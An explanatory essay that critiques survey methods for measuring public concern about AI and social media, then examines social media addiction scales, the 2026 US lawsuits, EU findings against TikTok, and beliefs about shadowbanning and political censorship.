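The top three concerns were clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down, and AI suffering was clearly last. Many adjacent concerns in between were too close to separate, so ideological bias ranking two places above discrimination means little. On average, participants were at least "somewhat concerned" about everything except AI suffering.

The longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference, and that researchers can give participants more detail without much risk of skewing the results. The numbers don't support so firm a conclusion. A confidence interval shows which effects are compatible with the data, but calculating one requires the standard deviation of participants' average ratings, which the report does not give. It can be estimated.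 The median participant averaged 2.63, and three quarters averaged more than 2. In a bell-shaped distribution, the lowest quarter begins about 0.67 standard deviations below the median, so one standard deviation would be about 0.63 ÷ 0.67, or roughly 0.9. Assuming that value for both groups,

standard error ≈ 0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.09

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.09 ≈ −0.04 to 0.32

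The true effect could easily be zero, but it could also be 0.3, equivalent to three in ten participants moving up one step on every item. An experiment of this size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.18. Hoes and Gilardi's null result is more informative because their experiment had over 25 times as many participants.

The report is also inconsistent about what counts as a small effect. It describes the effect of the longer descriptions as similar in size to that of some personal characteristics, including spirituality. Elsewhere it treats spirituality as a modest but real predictor of concern.

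An average over 16 items can also hide changes that cancel out. The long description of relationships with AI quotes a user who wrote, after an update to a companion app, that his wife was dead. The description of discrimination ends with the point that humans are often biased too, and that their biases may be harder to detect and fix. The first text may well have raised concern and the second lowered it.

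Even the short definitions differed in how alarming they were. The one for misinformation mentions damage to "public trust and democratic processes", while the one for job losses mentions only the replacement of human labour, not its consequences. This might have helped misinformation rank higher.

The experiment's main limitation is that it can't show how the list itself affected the answers. Both groups rated the same 16 concerns, so any effect of naming them would be the same in both and wouldn't show up in the comparison. Testing for that effect would require a third group that wrote down its concerns before seeing any list. Travis M. also names several worries that became prominent while the survey was running but were not on the list. These include AI's use of energy and water, so the ranking could not include environmental harm.

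### Which concerns each survey offered

The places of addiction, censorship and discrimination in the published rankings depend heavily on whether the researchers offered them as options:

| Source | Addiction | Censorship | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consultation, free answers | No prompt; some raised it, but it has no count of its own | No prompt; a few raised it | No prompt; counted with other algorithmic bias |
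| Claude users, interviews | No prompt; closest category is well-being and dependency | No prompt; closest category is overrestriction | No prompt; category for bias and discrimination |
| Civiqs, free answers | No prompt; closest category is dependence and loss of critical thinking | No prompt and no category | No prompt; category for biased programming and output |
| Reddit posts | No prompt; subcategory for addiction and over-reliance | No prompt; subcategory for over-moderation | No prompt; several subcategories of bias and unfairness |
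| Anthropic's survey, list | "Cognitive dependency" on the list | No result reported | No result reported |
| Verasight, list | Closest item is relationships with AI | No result reported | Bias on the list |
| Murray and colleagues, list about social media | "Addictive" on the list | No result reported | No result reported |
| Travis M., list | Closest item is relationships with AI | Closest items are authoritarian control and ideological bias | On the list |

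These lists cover censorship least well. None of them produced a result for the removal or hiding of users' posts, so they are not evidence that people care little about it. In the Clearer Thinking survey, someone angry about a deleted post could express this only by rating a different concern. "Authoritarian control" came third, but its definition covers surveillance and the suppression of freedoms by regimes and other powerful entities, and many people who rated it highly have probably never had a post removed.

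Discrimination shows the opposite pattern. People seldom bring it up, but most are concerned when they see it on a list. Its rank still depends on the other items on the list. It came third of the four issues that Verasight reported and tenth of the 16 in Clearer Thinking's survey, although it was in the lower half both times. Conservatives in the Clearer Thinking survey were slightly less concerned about discrimination and inequality, but not about the other 14 items.

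Comparisons of concern about addiction depend heavily on which concerns researchers treat as the same. A person can fear "cognitive dependency" without having trouble closing an app. The Clearer Thinking list had no item for compulsive use, but its long description of giving control to AI mentioned people "glued to their phones" by content that algorithms select. The short definition didn't mention this, so only the half of participants who saw the long description rated an item that included compulsive scrolling.

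The effect of dividing one concern among several items also depends on the answer format. On rating scales, a person can report being very concerned about discrimination, ideological bias and inequality at once. Civiqs put each respondent into a single category, so if it had divided bias by race, sex and politics, each part would have ranked lower than the whole.

### Interviews

Interviewers influence what people talk about, even though they don't normally read out a list of answers. When DeVito and colleagues asked young people about who saw their posts, they wrote each factor on a card as the participant mentioned it. An interviewer could instead bring cards printed with "addiction", "censorship" and "discrimination" and ask people to sort them by importance. That would be a closed question, even in a conversation. Everyone would rank censorship, including those who had never thought about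 it. Adding blank cards would help, but most would stay blank if people treated them as they treated the missing options in the 2008 election poll.

Follow-up questions can also affect which concerns are recorded, though less visibly. Suppose a user tells an interviewer, "I worry about my job, and about bias." The interviewer asks what might happen to the job, and the user talks about it for five minutes, so the transcript contains a detailed account of job loss and one word about bias. Software that counts only substantial mentions will record job loss as the user's only concern, mainly because the interviewer asked about it. Anthropic's chatbot adapted its follow-up questions to each reply, so this may have happened in some of its interviews.

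A neutral follow-up such as "Is there anything else?" mostly avoids suggesting a concern to the person, but many of the answers are vague. "Do you ever find it hard to stop scrolling?" gets a clearer answer, but the interviewer has introduced the subject. Researchers can use both if they count the concerns people raised before the specific question separately from those they raised after it.

Results can also depend on when an interviewer records an opinion. The researchers in Champaign found much more opposition to Facebook's filter in people's first reactions than at the end of the session.

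### Letting participants write the items

Some researchers try to combine the openness of a free answer with the convenience of a list. In Salganik and Levy's design, the wiki survey, participants choose between two statements and then get another pair. They can stop at any time or add a statement of their own, which later participants vote on. A statistical model uses the votes to give each statement a score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance that a randomly chosen participant would prefer it to another randomly chosen statement.

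New York City used a wiki survey in 2010 to collect ideas for making the city greener. Officials supplied 25 ideas, and over about four months 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and submitted 464 ideas of their own. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants, and officials would have missed them by asking only about their own list. This doesn't show that participants had better ideas, because they also supplied most of the pool. Even if officials approved only half of the submissions, participants wrote about 90 per cent of the ideas, so they would be expected to have about nine of the top ten if both groups' ideas were equally good.

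The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) applied the method to language models. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, income and region, voted on ways to complete an unfinished sentence about AI safety ending in "I want to make sure". The organisation wrote 92 of the statements and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. If authorship were unrelated to ranking, that would happen about once in 330 tries, so this is stronger evidence than New York's that the organisers had missed something. However, statements added late collect fewer votes, and statements with few votes are more likely to get extreme scores, high or low.

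The winning statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because "over reliance" on something they don't understand is a huge concern. This combines a wish for understanding with a worry about over-reliance, and the votes don't show which of the two people supported. A polling company would have split the statement in two. The Collective Intelligence Project learned more from a discussion between six participants and OpenAI. Some feared losing the ability to think critically, and one said she could see herself "falling into that same trap" with ChatGPT. But the six had volunteered, so their experiences may not be typical.

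The unfinished sentence also influenced the results. "I want to make sure" is easier to complete with a remedy than with a complaint, and many of the statements the organisation wrote itself were about how to measure and reduce risks. The organisation found that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. That may be true, but the wording made governance easy to ask for.

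Organisers of such surveys also have to moderate what participants submit. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and statements it could not act on, including one that said humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". It kept a statement calling for an end to regulation so that AI could "run wild", and this statement came last. The organisation concluded that people reject the "Wild West" and want regulation. The votes support that conclusion, but they don't show how many people would have rejected AI altogether, because nobody could vote for that option.

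After the vote, the staff grouped the statements into 15 categories. They put censorship under "Misuse", next to scams, hacking and weapons, so a post that a platform removes by mistake is as hard to place in these categories as in the MIT repository. Concerns about people being treated differently because of their religion, culture, politics or gender had their own category, which ranked eighth by average score.

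Comparing pairs of statements is harder to manipulate than an open consultation. Participants can't choose which statements they see, so an organised group would have to vote many times to push its favourite up. In the EU consultation on the Digital Services Act, by contrast, copied answers could directly inflate the count for disinformation. But scores from paired comparisons are only relative, so a statement can beat most of the others even if hardly anyone is worried about any of them.

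Velez (2024), in *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys*, keeps the rating scale and asks every participant to contribute an issue. In September 2023, 820 Americans each described an issue that mattered to them. GPT-4, a language model, turned each answer into a short label, and the label joined a shared list unless it was irrelevant or too similar to one already there. Participants then rated their own issue and eight others on a five-point scale. To choose the eight, an algorithm drew a random number for each issue from the range where its true average rating probably lay, and favoured issues with high draws. Highly rated issues therefore appeared often, but new ones could also appear because their ranges were still wide enough to produce high draws.

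Velez started the list with eight issues from Gallup's polls. Two of them, race relations and the decline of ethics and family, were among the lower-rated issues, while the cost of living and the affordability of healthcare were near the top. People also gave high ratings to issues that ordinary lists would probably leave out, such as privacy protections and access to mental health care.

This method needs many participants. With nine ratings each, 820 people produce 7,380 ratings, enough for 50 ratings on each of at most 147 issues. The algorithm also makes it hard to study unpopular issues, because an issue that gets a few low ratings early will appear less often and has little chance to recover. Velez notes that researchers who also want to cover rare items could show all items equally often. They would then have fewer ratings for the leading issues.

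Complaints about algorithms are most likely to be lost when answers are turned into labels. Suppose the nurse writes, "My video is still up, but nobody sees it any more." A model might shorten this to "censorship" and then discard it because "removal of posts" is already on the list. Later participants would rate the removal of posts but again not the loss of an audience, even though this time a user had described it. Researchers can reduce this risk by setting a stricter standard for what counts as a duplicate, but then the list fills up with near-copies and each item gets fewer ratings.

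## Addiction: what users mean by it and what researchers measure

"Addictive" was one of the negative descriptions of social media that people in the UK agreed with most strongly in the survey by Murray and colleagues, but their agreement doesn't show what they meant by the word. Suppose one of the nurse's followers opens the app in bed to watch a single video and puts her phone down an hour later, annoyed with herself. She may tell a friend she is addicted, meaning that she spent longer than she intended. A psychologist would use the word only for a lasting pattern of symptoms, such as cravings, distress when she can't get online, and continued use even though it is damaging her work. A regulator might call the app addictive because the next video starts before she has decided to watch it.

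These claims can all be true of the same person, but none of them implies the others. Most users of an app designed to keep them watching may lose no more than an hour's sleep, and people can develop compulsions, such as washing their hands, that no designer helped cause.

### How a symptom scale works

No physical test can detect an addiction to social media, so researchers rely on questionnaires. The most widely used one for social media in general, according to Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022), in *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. It has six items, each covering a symptom that psychologists consider part of any behavioural addiction, and its wording follows the diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder. The items below paraphrase the version in *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity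 for the Prediction of Individual Differences*, and the answers are ones the nurse's follower might give:

| Symptom | How often in the last year have you... | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | spent a lot of time thinking about social media or planning to use it? | 3 |
| Tolerance | felt an urge to use it more and more? | 3 |
| Mood modification | used it to forget about personal problems? | 5 |
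| Relapse | tried to cut down and failed? | 4 |
| Withdrawal | become restless or troubled when you weren't allowed to use it? | 2 |
| Conflict | used it so much that your job or studies suffered? | 2 |

Answers run from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals range from 6 to 30. Hers is 19, and participants in the study that supplied the wording averaged 14.18. Whether 19 makes her an addict depends on the scoring rule, and researchers use at least seven:

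| Rule for counting someone as addicted or at risk | Does she count? |
|---|---|
| At least 4 on all six items | No |
| At least 4 on four or more items | No |
| At least 3 on all six items | No |
| At least 3 on four or more items | Yes |
| Total of at least 18 | Yes |
| Total of at least 19 | Yes |
| Total of at least 24 | No |

Cheng and colleagues applied the first four rules to the same answers from 573 British and 474 American adults. Under the strictest rule, 1 per cent of the British sample and almost none of the American sample counted as addicted. Under the most lenient, the figures were 15 and 11 per cent. Only the rule changed, so a headline about how many people are addicted means little without the rule used to count them.

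The cut-off of 19 comes from *Problematic Social Media Use* (Bányai, Zsila and colleagues, 2017), a study in which 5,961 Hungarian secondary-school students completed the scale. The researchers used software to sort the students into groups with similar answers, then looked for the total score that best separated the highest-scoring group, 4.5 per cent of the sample, from everyone else. Members of this group used social media for more than 30 hours a week and had lower self-esteem and more symptoms of depression than the others. The group therefore differs from other students in more than its scores, although depression may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. The study included no clinically diagnosed cases, and Bányai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't replace clinical validation.

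Other researchers use different cut-off scores. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses 18 and notes that no cut-off has been universally validated. *Risk Factors Associated With Social Media Addiction* uses 24, which it attributes to the "gold standard of clinical diagnosis".

Clinicians have no agreed criteria for such a diagnosis. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*, a paper from 2026, states that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists addiction to social networks as a separate disorder. The ICD-11 does include gaming disorder, and the DSM lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. People may still be addicted to social media, but without an entry in either manual, a high score on the Bergen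 scale is not a diagnosis.

### Instagram users who call themselves addicted

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared what people call themselves with what a symptom scale finds. They surveyed 380 American adults, roughly representative of the country's Instagram users, who according to Nautilus opened the app at least once a month. Half were women, and the average age was 44. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), a press release about the study, gives the main results:

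- 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram;
- 5 per cent substantially agreed;
- 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so chance alone could have moved the figure anywhere between roughly 1 and 4 per cent. The gap between 2 and 18 per cent is too wide to be due to chance, but much of it comes from the thresholds used. The 18 per cent includes everyone who "somewhat" agreed that they were addicted, while the 2 per cent includes only people with a strong pattern of symptoms. If we count only those who clearly thought they were addicted, the 18 per cent falls to 5.

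The choice of scoring rule could narrow it further. The Americans in Cheng and colleagues' study had almost the same average age, and up to 11 per cent of them counted as addicted to social media of any kind. Anderson thinks the true share for Instagram is even lower. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, he argues that a professional would have to examine everyone in the at-risk group and probably wouldn't diagnose them all.

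Anderson and Wood suggest that the news media may have taught people to describe frequent use as addiction. They found 4,383 articles in American news outlets from November 2021 to November 2024 that contained the phrase "social media addiction", but only 50 with "social media habit". The count probably exaggerates a real imbalance, because a journalist writing about someone who checks Instagram out of habit has many ways to say so and would seldom choose such a stiff phrase. The count also can't show whether journalists or their readers used the word "addiction" first.

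For the second part of the study, Anderson and Wood recruited another 824 adult Instagram users and divided them into two groups. One group reflected on their addiction to Instagram and then answered questions about how much control they had over their use and whom they blamed for overusing it. The other group answered the same questions without reflecting first. People who had thought of their use as an addiction felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

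This is close to a framing effect. If a survey asks people whether they are addicted before asking whether they can control their use, they may report less control because of the first question. Still, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "addiction". According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the comparison group didn't reflect on anything, so thinking for a few minutes about one's bad habits might have had the same effect. A third group that reflected on Instagram as a habit would have shown whether the word itself made a difference.

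It is also unclear whether all the effects were harmful. Feeling less in control could discourage people from trying to cut down, but people who blame the platform are partly right if the feed's design contributes to their overuse.

### Addicted to friends

Some researchers doubt that the scales measure addiction. Satchell and colleagues (2021) made the point with a satirical study, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*, by rewording items from widely cited scales of problematic social media use to ask about spending time with friends. Reworded this way, the Bergen item on salience would ask how often people had spent a lot of time thinking about their friends or planning to see them.

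The researchers tested the new questionnaire on 807 people and found it reasonably sound by the usual standards. The items grouped into three factors, people gave similar answers four weeks later, and the scores were related to personality traits in plausible ways. Under the same kind of rule that researchers use for social media addiction, which requires only some of the symptoms, 69 per cent of participants were classed as addicted to their friends.

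The study shows that the usual statistical checks can't tell an addiction from an ordinary attachment, not that social media addiction is imaginary. If a questionnaire about alcohol were reworded to ask about water, nearly everyone would report distress at going without, but alcoholism would still exist. Addiction and attachment are especially hard to separate on the items about salience and mood, because people think a lot about whatever they care about and turn to it when they are sad. The nurse's follower got 8 of her 19 points from those two items. If she mostly uses the app to message her sister, her high score may reflect how close they are.

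What people report about their digital media use corresponds only partly to logged use. Parry and colleagues (2021) combined 106 comparisons of the two in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*. The correlation between estimated and logged time was only 0.38. For scales of problematic use it was 0.25, so logged time accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

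The first correlation is a problem for any study that asks people how many hours they spend online. The second is harder to interpret, because logs record how long people used an app but not whether they wanted to, and a good addiction scale shouldn't simply reproduce the number of hours. A person who runs a shop's Instagram account may spend six hours a day on it and stop easily when work ends. Someone else may spend only 40 minutes a day on the app, all of it during lectures for a course she is failing.

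### What the thresholds may miss

Anderson and Wood treat users' own descriptions of addiction as mistaken when they differ from the symptom scale. But the scale also relies on users' answers about themselves, and a user who says "I'm addicted" may be reporting something that the scale's threshold excludes.

*Social Networking Addiction Among Hong Kong University Students* reports that 44.9 per cent of the students surveyed had tried to spend less time on social media and failed, but only 21.5 per cent had enough symptoms to count as addicted. Even if every student classed as addicted was among those who had failed to cut down, more than half of that group would still fall below the threshold. These students might well say they were addicted. That would be an exaggeration by clinical standards, but they would be right that they had lost some control.

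Cheng and colleagues also used software to sort their participants into low-risk, at-risk and high-risk groups. They report that only 2 to 43 per cent of the people classified as addicted by the three stricter scoring rules belonged to the high-risk group. That can hardly be correct, because those people were among the highest scorers in the sample. The paper has probably swapped the labels of two measures, since the numbers make sense if the stricter rules found only 2 to 43 per cent of the high-risk group. If so, a researcher who uses a strict rule will miss most of that group.

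Some scales count the everyday meaning of addiction as a symptom. *Problematic Social-Networks-Use in German Children and Adolescents* uses four questions from a longer test, including how often people spend more time on social networks and messaging than they intended. The follower who lost an hour would score highly on that question. On the Bergen scale, the same evening would not count unless she had also been trying to cut down or was too tired to work the next day.

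The reply has limits, because many people fail to keep to a diet or a budget without being addicted to food or shopping. Calling every failed resolution an addiction would make the word useless to the few who need treatment. "Loss of control" describes most of these users better than "addiction" or "no problem". A survey could check this directly by asking people whether they spend more time than they want to, whether they have tried to stop, and what happened when they tried.

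### Where specialists disagree

Anderson and Wood regard most heavy use as habit, meaning behaviour that people repeat in the same circumstances until they do it without deciding to. The follower reaches for her phone because she is in bed, much as other people turn on the radio when they get into the car. On this view, she needs fewer cues rather than therapy. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, lists recommendations of this kind, such as turning off notifications, keeping the phone out of sight and setting its screen to greyscale.

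The other commentator, Esther Rincón, accepts the distinction but warns against playing down the problem. She says a habit has become an addiction when a person feels restless or irritable after missing the nightly scroll, needs more and more time to get the same relief, and carries on despite the damage. She describes very serious cases in clinical practice, including children who are failing at school. Patients usually seek help for anxiety, depression or a drug problem, and it is the clinician who discovers that they are addicted to Instagram. A study that relies on people's own reports may therefore miss the worst problems, because the people who have them may not recognise them.

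Martín-María considers the participants' average age of 44 the study's most important limitation and would like the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Her point is strong because the public argument about addictive feeds is mostly about teenagers, and the study provides no evidence about them.

More than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines assessed 26 claims for *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use on adolescent mental health*, a 2025 paper by Valerio Capraro and colleagues. They used the Delphi method, in which experts judge statements over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording between rounds. Between 92 and 97 per cent rated the main conclusions as at least somewhat accurate. These included that teenagers' smartphone and social media use correlates with attention problems and behavioural addiction, and that evidence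 for measures such as age limits and school phone bans is still preliminary.

Such broad agreement was possible partly because the conclusions are so cautious. A correlation between use and addiction is almost guaranteed when addiction questionnaires ask about heavy use. Sceptics and campaigners can both accept that correlation without accepting that feeds make teenagers ill.

The dispute is about causes. The psychologist Candice Odgers set out the sceptical case in a 2024 *Nature* review of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. She wrote that researchers had looked for effects as large as Haidt proposed and had found none, or small and mixed associations. She added that studies following young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems used social media more,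 or differently. The consensus statement's conclusion about addiction does not contradict her.

### The American trials

Courts have had to decide cases while specialists were still arguing. On 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and the jury awarded her $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by mid-July both companies had appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

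*The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), from the technology news site Techdirt, objects that the verdicts rest on an idea of addiction that experts keep rejecting. It also objects to the legal strategy. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs' lawyers got around that protection by presenting the way a platform selects and displays posts as a product defect.

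The scientific objection is weaker than it sounds. A jury in a case like this decides whether a product harmed one person, and the product can have harmed her even if no manual lists her condition. Anderson and Wood's 2 per cent figure comes from middle-aged adults, so it is weak evidence about a child. Odgers raises a harder question for the plaintiffs, which is whether the app caused the trouble or a troubled child turned to the app, and one verdict can't answer that for anyone else.

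The largest case never reached a verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, a week or so into a trial in Oakland, California. The states had accused it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. They also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, so the money is not a price for addictive design alone. It equals about a month of Meta's revenue in 2025. Under the proposed terms, which Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, sets out, Meta will:

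- put a hard limit on the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, and add pauses;
- stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays;
- limit features that encourage comparison, such as counts of likes;
- check ages more reliably and give parents better controls.

The states' lawyers spoke of addiction, but most of these measures would make sense even if Anderson and Wood are entirely right. Removing notifications takes away a cue, and a pause gives people a chance to notice what they are doing. Both are standard ways to break a habit.

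A trial over individual plaintiffs' claims, which Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) described as only the second of its kind, was due in Los Angeles that autumn. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). That left Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as the only defendant. On 2 November it announced settlements with two plaintiffs, which ended the trial before it had properly begun (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The March verdict therefore remained the only jury verdict on an individual's claim of this kind.

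### The European case against TikTok

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can act against a large platform for failing to assess or reduce a risk properly, without showing that any particular person became ill. On 6 February 2026 it published preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Act, naming infinite scroll (a feed with no end), autoplay and highly personalised recommendations.

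According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission reasoned that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode", which is a fair description of a habit. The Commission adopted the users' word, "addictive", but it was objecting to something closer to the follower's lost hour than to the symptoms on the Bergen scale.

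TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. A fine can reach 6 per cent of global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

The Commission issued more preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on the "rabbit hole effect". The November findings concern what people see rather than how long they watch. The more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok's main feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission faulted TikTok for assessing this risk inadequately and failing to reduce it. In its own risk assessments, TikTok had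 identified some of the problems, but the Commission's investigators concluded that it had not analysed them properly.

A teenager could be harmed in this way without being addicted in any sense, because twenty minutes a day is enough time to watch many videos about self-harm. A limit on screen time would not change the order in which videos appear, so TikTok could fix the faults in the February findings without fixing those in the November findings.

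Officials told journalists that the TikTok case was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's practice of recommending whatever keeps people engaged. One said the investigation was "addressing a business model". The findings are not final, and TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and contest it (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

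## Censorship: removal, reduced visibility and suspected political bias

The European case against TikTok is about videos that a feed shows too often. Many users complain instead that a platform shows their own posts to too few people, or to nobody, and they call this censorship.

Lawyers mostly use "censorship" to mean suppression by the state. In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech but leaves private companies free to delete posts. Users apply the word to any removal, demotion or ban they consider unjust, whoever is responsible.

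Many Americans don't know that the First Amendment restricts only the government. Noveck (2026), in *Americans value press freedom, but new surveys show support for restrictions*, reports that 58 per cent know the Constitution protects the press from the government, but only 33 per cent know that it does not protect the press from private companies such as social media firms. In Goldberg's *Free Speech Online* (2026), fewer than half of respondents correctly rejected the claim that the First Amendment obliges Facebook to let everyone speak freely on its pages. Respondents who answered more such questions correctly were much less likely to want constitutional free-speech protections to cover social media, even after adjustment for age, education, party and other characteristics.

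Teaching users the law might not end their complaints. People may believe that the law requires platforms to host everyone because they already think it should. And a user who learns that Facebook may legally delete her post can still think that Facebook was wrong to do it.

Private moderation is also harder to distinguish from state censorship when officials put pressure on companies. Calvert (2025), in *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech*, mentions an executive order in which President Trump criticised the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove conservative-leaning posts. If a company deletes a post because it fears the government, the state has helped to cause a private company's decision.

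### What the author of a post can see

Some forms of moderation are easier to detect than others. APA's *The democratic perils of hidden moderation* (2025) describes three that platforms use without telling the author, which appear here beside an ordinary removal and an ordinary flop:

| What happened | What the author sees | What a friend sees |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed the post and said so | A notice | No post |
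| The platform hid a comment from everyone else | The comment in its usual place | No comment |
| The platform unlinked a hashtag | The post with its hashtag | The post on the author's profile, but not under the hashtag |
| The algorithm stopped recommending the post | The post, with few views | The post on the profile and in search |
| The post bored people | The post, with few views | The post on the profile and in search |

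A user can find out in a minute whether a comment has been hidden by looking for it on a friend's phone. This check is little help with the last two rows, because a recommendation algorithm never shows a post to everyone, so the post's absence from one friend's feed proves nothing.

The nurse whose video got 40 views instead of 900 can therefore only estimate the odds. Suppose her platform demotes 2 per cent of all videos. Of those, 80 per cent get fewer than 50 views, and so do 6 per cent of the videos it leaves alone. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a video with so few views was a demoted one is

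(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.06) ≈ 0.21

On these invented numbers, about four in five creators who blamed a demotion for such a result would be wrong, although the nurse is right. Users also miss real demotions. If one had cut the nurse's audience from 900 to 700, she probably wouldn't have suspected it. The number of people who believe a platform has demoted them could therefore be much higher or much lower than the number it has actually demoted.

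The platform could settle the matter by looking up the video's score. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act generally requires it to tell users when it demotes their posts for breaking the law or its rules, and to explain why. Demoting a post without telling the user may therefore be unlawful there, even if the demotion is justified.

### Shadowbans and denials

Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have all denied shadowbanning users or distanced themselves from the practice, according to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*. Yet Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022) notes that YouTube and Facebook openly acknowledge reducing the reach of what they call "borderline content".

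Both statements can be true if a company uses "shadowban" only for hiding someone completely, but a user who has lost 95 per cent of her audience is unlikely to care about the distinction. A patent that Meta filed in 2011 also makes its position look awkward. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, by the researcher who conducted a national survey on the subject, describes the patented system, which keeps showing a blocked comment to the person who wrote it so that she doesn't notice. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's patents don't necessarily cover technology it uses. That is a fair answer, since a patent shows that someone at the company had the idea, but not that the company used it.

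Kelley Cotter, a communication researcher, interviewed Instagram influencers about the dispute and calls the companies' behaviour "black box gaslighting". She argues that because outsiders can't inspect the algorithm, a company's flat denial can make users doubt what they have seen. The interviews can't establish that Instagram demoted any of these influencers, but they do explain why denials persuade so few people, since the company they suspect is the only one that could prove them wrong.

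Some users try to get around this by pooling evidence. Researchers at the University of Michigan found people testing each other's suspicions and reporting back, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". This works well for hidden comments and missing search results. For lost recommendations, a group would need many similar posts from comparable accounts to tell a demotion from bad luck.

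In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights non-profit, 9.2 per cent of American social media users believed they had been shadowbanned in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The figure was 8.1 per cent for Facebook and 3.2 per cent for TikTok.

The questionnaire, which CDT (2022) published in full, first asked whether people had known or suspected that a platform was blocking their posts from public view or from other users' feeds, "even though it appeared to you that you were still posting as usual". It then said that some people call this shadowbanning. This order let people report the experience even if they had never heard the term, and avoided prompting those who had picked it up from a video to use it.

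But the 9.2 per cent combines people who said they knew with people who had "a feeling". One sign the questionnaire listed was a fall in likes, comments and shares, which also happens when a post is dull. The questionnaire also described posts as "blocked", so a user whose posts still reached a few people could reasonably have answered either way. The survey left out people aged 70 and over and those who visit social media less than a few times a week.

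When CDT asked people who thought they had been shadowbanned why it had happened, 39 per cent blamed their political views and 29 per cent their positions on social issues. They could choose several reasons from a list, and no platform had confirmed any of them. These users were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender (having a gender different from the one recorded at birth). Republicans and transgender people seldom accuse platforms of the same bias, so at least some of these users are probably wrong about the motive, or different biases affect them.

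### What Americans believe about political censorship

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans four times how likely it is that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". Anderson (2024), in *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*, gives the share who answered "very" or "somewhat" likely, counting independents with the party they lean towards:

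| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72% | 85% | 62% |
| 2020 | 73% | 90% | 59% |
| 2022 | 77% | 92% | 66% |
| 2024 | 83% | 93% | 74% |

The 2024 survey had 10,133 respondents and a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the rise. The Republican share was already too high to rise much, and most of the increase since 2020 came from Democrats. Republicans are still much surer of their answer, with 66 per cent saying "very likely" compared with 25 per cent of Democrats.

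Some Democrats may have changed their minds about which side major technology companies favour. The share who thought the companies supported conservative views over liberal ones rose from 16 per cent in 2018 to 25 per cent in 2024, though half still thought they treated both sides equally. Among Republicans, 71 per cent saw a bias towards liberals. A rise in the overall share of people who think platforms censor can therefore include people who disagree about which side is censored.

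The 83 per cent figure is also weaker evidence of discontent than it seems, because respondents judged whether censorship was likely, not whether it was common or wrong. A platform that bans praise for a terrorist movement is intentionally suppressing a political viewpoint it finds objectionable, so a respondent who approves of the ban could truthfully answer "very likely". The question also supplies the word "censor" and offers no milder alternative such as "remove under their rules" (Pew Research Center, 2024).

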